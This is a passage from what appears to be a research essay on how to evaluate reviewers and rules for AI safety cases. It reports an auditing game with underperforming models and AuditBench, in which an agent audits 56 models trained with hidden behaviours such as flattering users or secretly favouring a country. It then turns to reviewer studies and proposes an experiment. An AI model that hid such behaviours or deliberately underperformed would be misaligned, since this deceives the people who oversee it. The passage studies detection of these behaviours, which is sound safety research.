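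Five models are too few to measure the team's skill, since someone tossing a coin for each would get at most one right 19% of the time. The more useful result is how the team combined its evidence. Detectors that read the models' internal activity correctly pointed to one underperforming model but also gave false alarms. The team relied too heavily on transcripts and prompting, where the harmless models' odd habits looked suspicious. A fixed rule might have given the detectors more weight, but it might also have repeated their false alarms.

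Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used many more models in *AuditBench* and replaced the human team with an AI agent. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country's interests. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An investigation counted as successful if any guess was right.

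| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of another program's audit | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A second model that writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

More evidence sometimes made the agent worse. After reading the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and half the time its questions tested ideas taken from the summaries. An expert given a lot of evidence could make the same mistake, so a comparison of rules with reviewers should vary how much evidence they receive.

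The success rate also depended on how the researchers trained the models, ranging from 51% for the easiest type to 22% for the hardest. Nobody knows which type, if any, resembles a frontier model that develops a problem by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow, deliberate training may make the behaviour easier to find. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the main results don't measure how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. A test of safety verdicts needs to include harmless models too, as the experiment by Taylor and colleagues did.

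### Forecasts and later defeaters

Researchers could also score a rule on the short-term forecasts suggested earlier for calibrating reviewers, such as how long a filter will withstand a red team. These questions are about real systems and can be hard enough to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Before six of the experiments in the sabotage study, researchers predicted the answers to the main questions. About 40% of their predictions were correct, 28% partly correct and 33% wrong, and AI models did about equally well.

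Success at such forecasts may not carry over to catastrophes. Also, if a reviewer predicts many incidents, the developer may monitor the system more closely and find more of them, which would make the reviewer look right. Researchers should therefore keep forecasts of incidents secret until the results are in.

Rules and reviewers could also be compared by the number of defeaters that people discover after approval. These are flaws in real safety cases that the review missed. But the number depends on how hard people look, and an argument can be badly flawed even if the system is safe.

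The major advantage of this criterion is that a refused system still has a safety case to examine. A new team could spend the same number of hours on every case, approved or refused, without knowing the original verdict. This would give researchers some evidence on the disagreements that deployment outcomes can't resolve, but only about the quality of the argument.

### What reviewers miss in conventional safety cases

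Engineers have reviewed safety cases for decades, but there is little experimental evidence on how well they do it. In a small study reported in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers separately read three real safety cases and mark faulty reasoning. The reviewers then agreed on which of their objections were valid.

| Safety case | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
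|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storage of radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic management across Europe | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Only eight of the 45 fallacies were found by both reviewers. In the first case, 15 of the 29 fallacies were instances of one faulty inference, which reviewer A stopped marking after the first few. If that inference is counted once, the case has 15 distinct fallacies, only one of which was found by both reviewers.

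The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many fallacies both reviewers missed. In the air traffic management case, reviewer B found four of reviewer A's ten, or 40%. If B also found 40% of all the fallacies, the total was 20, since B found eight, and both reviewers missed about six. The number missed is probably higher, because both reviewers are likely to notice the obvious fallacies. The same calculation would work for defeaters in AI safety cases, with more reviewers and larger numbers.

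Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would look for fallacies with or without the team's list of common types. Graydon's later survey, *Formal Assurance Arguments*, covers 20 papers that propose writing safety arguments in a more formal notation, often so that software can check them. None of the papers provided substantial evidence of a benefit.

Graydon also points out that none of the types of fallacy found in the three safety cases is strictly an error of logical form. Software would accept the argument that banks are next to rivers and the Desert Bank is a bank, so the Desert Bank is next to a river, although a person sees at once that "bank" has two meanings. An automated gate that checks only logical form would therefore miss most of the flaws that human reviewers have found.

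Most evidence on whether diagrams help comes from the neighbouring field of security risk. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that master's students understood risks better from tables than from diagrams with icons. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* reports that tables were better for simple questions and for some complex ones. Reviewers must understand a document to find its flaws, but these experiments did not test whether people found any. Hobbs tested a different question, whether the notation influences the structure of a safety argument.

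### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases make this problem worse. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), she wrote that confirmation bias leads people to produce incorrect safety cases and that reviewers suffer from the same bias. She thought that specific requirements based on past experience would work better than asking certifiers to evaluate each argument. Such requirements resemble fixed rules, but AI regulators have much less experience to base them on.

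Others in the discussion disagreed. Peter Ladkin asked why the people who approve civil aircraft designs don't show the same bias if it is such a big problem. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* objected that the term originally described a narrower pattern, in which people act on a belief and become surer of it as a result. Another participant noted that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review. That is compatible with Leveson's concern, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* proposes the same remedy when developers write their own cases. But neither side cited an experiment comparing reviewers who saw the developer's argument with reviewers who saw only the evidence.

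The inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 is often cited in support of the critics. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, its report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and described a "culture of paper safety". But the inquiry recommended reforming safety cases rather than abolishing them. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* says it called for shorter documents, written in-house and renamed "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* likewise argues that safety cases written only to satisfy a requirement have little value, and that the solution is better practice rather than new notation or tools.

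Accident records haven't settled the dispute. Peter Wilkinson, in a review of Leveson's work, quotes her claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, claims that major accidents in the North Sea stopped once safety cases were introduced. Both comparisons are weak. Dangerous industries have more reason to adopt safety cases, which could explain the higher rates Leveson describes. In Zotov's example, other things changed at the same time, and major accidents are rare. An industry that averaged one every ten years would still have about a 14% chance of going 20 years without one.

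### A proposed experiment

The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative. Researchers write 80 short safety cases for fictional AI systems, each with test scores, red-team reports, audits, incident logs and expert ratings. Each case has a sound version and one with a planted flaw that invalidates the conclusion, making 160 files. Yu and colleagues note that authors may assume reviewers know as much about a system as its developers do, so the files must be self-contained.

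One source of realistic flaws is *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which sorts defeaters from six safety arguments into seven categories. Independent experts check each flaw, as in *Tampered ML*. The people who design the rule don't see the flaws, so that they can't write gates specifically to catch them.

Three methods then judge every file, and no participant sees both versions of the same case.

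| Method | Who scores the evidence | How the scores become a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided expert | One expert, informally | The expert forms an overall impression |
| Structured panel | Three experts, separately | They discuss the sub-claims one at a time, then pool their estimates |
| Equal-weight rule with gates | The same three experts, before their discussion | The rule averages scores within each sub-claim and requires a minimum for each |

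The rule and the panel start from the same scores, so any difference between their results comes from what happens after scoring. Applying the rule again to the scores after the discussion would separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the rule. The difference between the unaided experts and the rule is harder to interpret, because the rule also benefits from three people scoring each item separately.

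The researchers fix the gates in advance, using practice files. All three methods produce a probability or score, so the researchers can compare missed flaws and false alarms at the same approval rate. Otherwise, the most cautious method would seem best at finding flaws. The participants also describe any flaw they find. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) offers a scale for marking these descriptions, with 0 for absent, 1 for generic and 2 for specific and reasonable. The rule can't describe a flaw, but the researchers can check whether the gate that failed belongs to the flawed sub-claim.

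With 90 minutes of reading per file and 30 minutes for each panel's discussion, this stage takes 1,200 hours of expert time. If each review took as long as the review of Google DeepMind's safety case, the total would be over 50 person-years. The files must therefore be much shorter than real safety cases, which may favour the unaided experts because they have less to keep in mind. The number of files, 160, is close to the earlier estimate of 155 for a ten-point difference, but one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other, so a reliable result might need more files and many different experts.

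In the second stage, each file gets a one-page notice of a change in deployment conditions, such as internet access for an office assistant or access for a new group of users. The change breaks a sub-claim in half of the sound files and makes no difference in the other half. The experts and panels take 30 minutes to revise their verdicts, which adds 320 hours. The researchers apply the rule both in its original form and with triggers that suspend evidence affected by the change. The original rule will miss every new problem, because its inputs stay the same. The rule with triggers should catch more of them but will probably also block some systems for harmless changes. The experts would show that their judgement adds something here if they caught as many problems as the rule with triggers and raised fewer false alarms.

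The same data would show whether one-way overrides help. The researchers can count how many flawed cases and how many sound cases the rule approved but the panel would have refused. They could also test Leveson's concern by giving another group of experts the evidence without the developer's argument.

An easier first step would be to have several experts use the scoring forms on the 22 records that Shenoy and colleagues have released. This would show whether they give the same evidence similar scores, but 22 records are too few to compare the accuracy of the methods.
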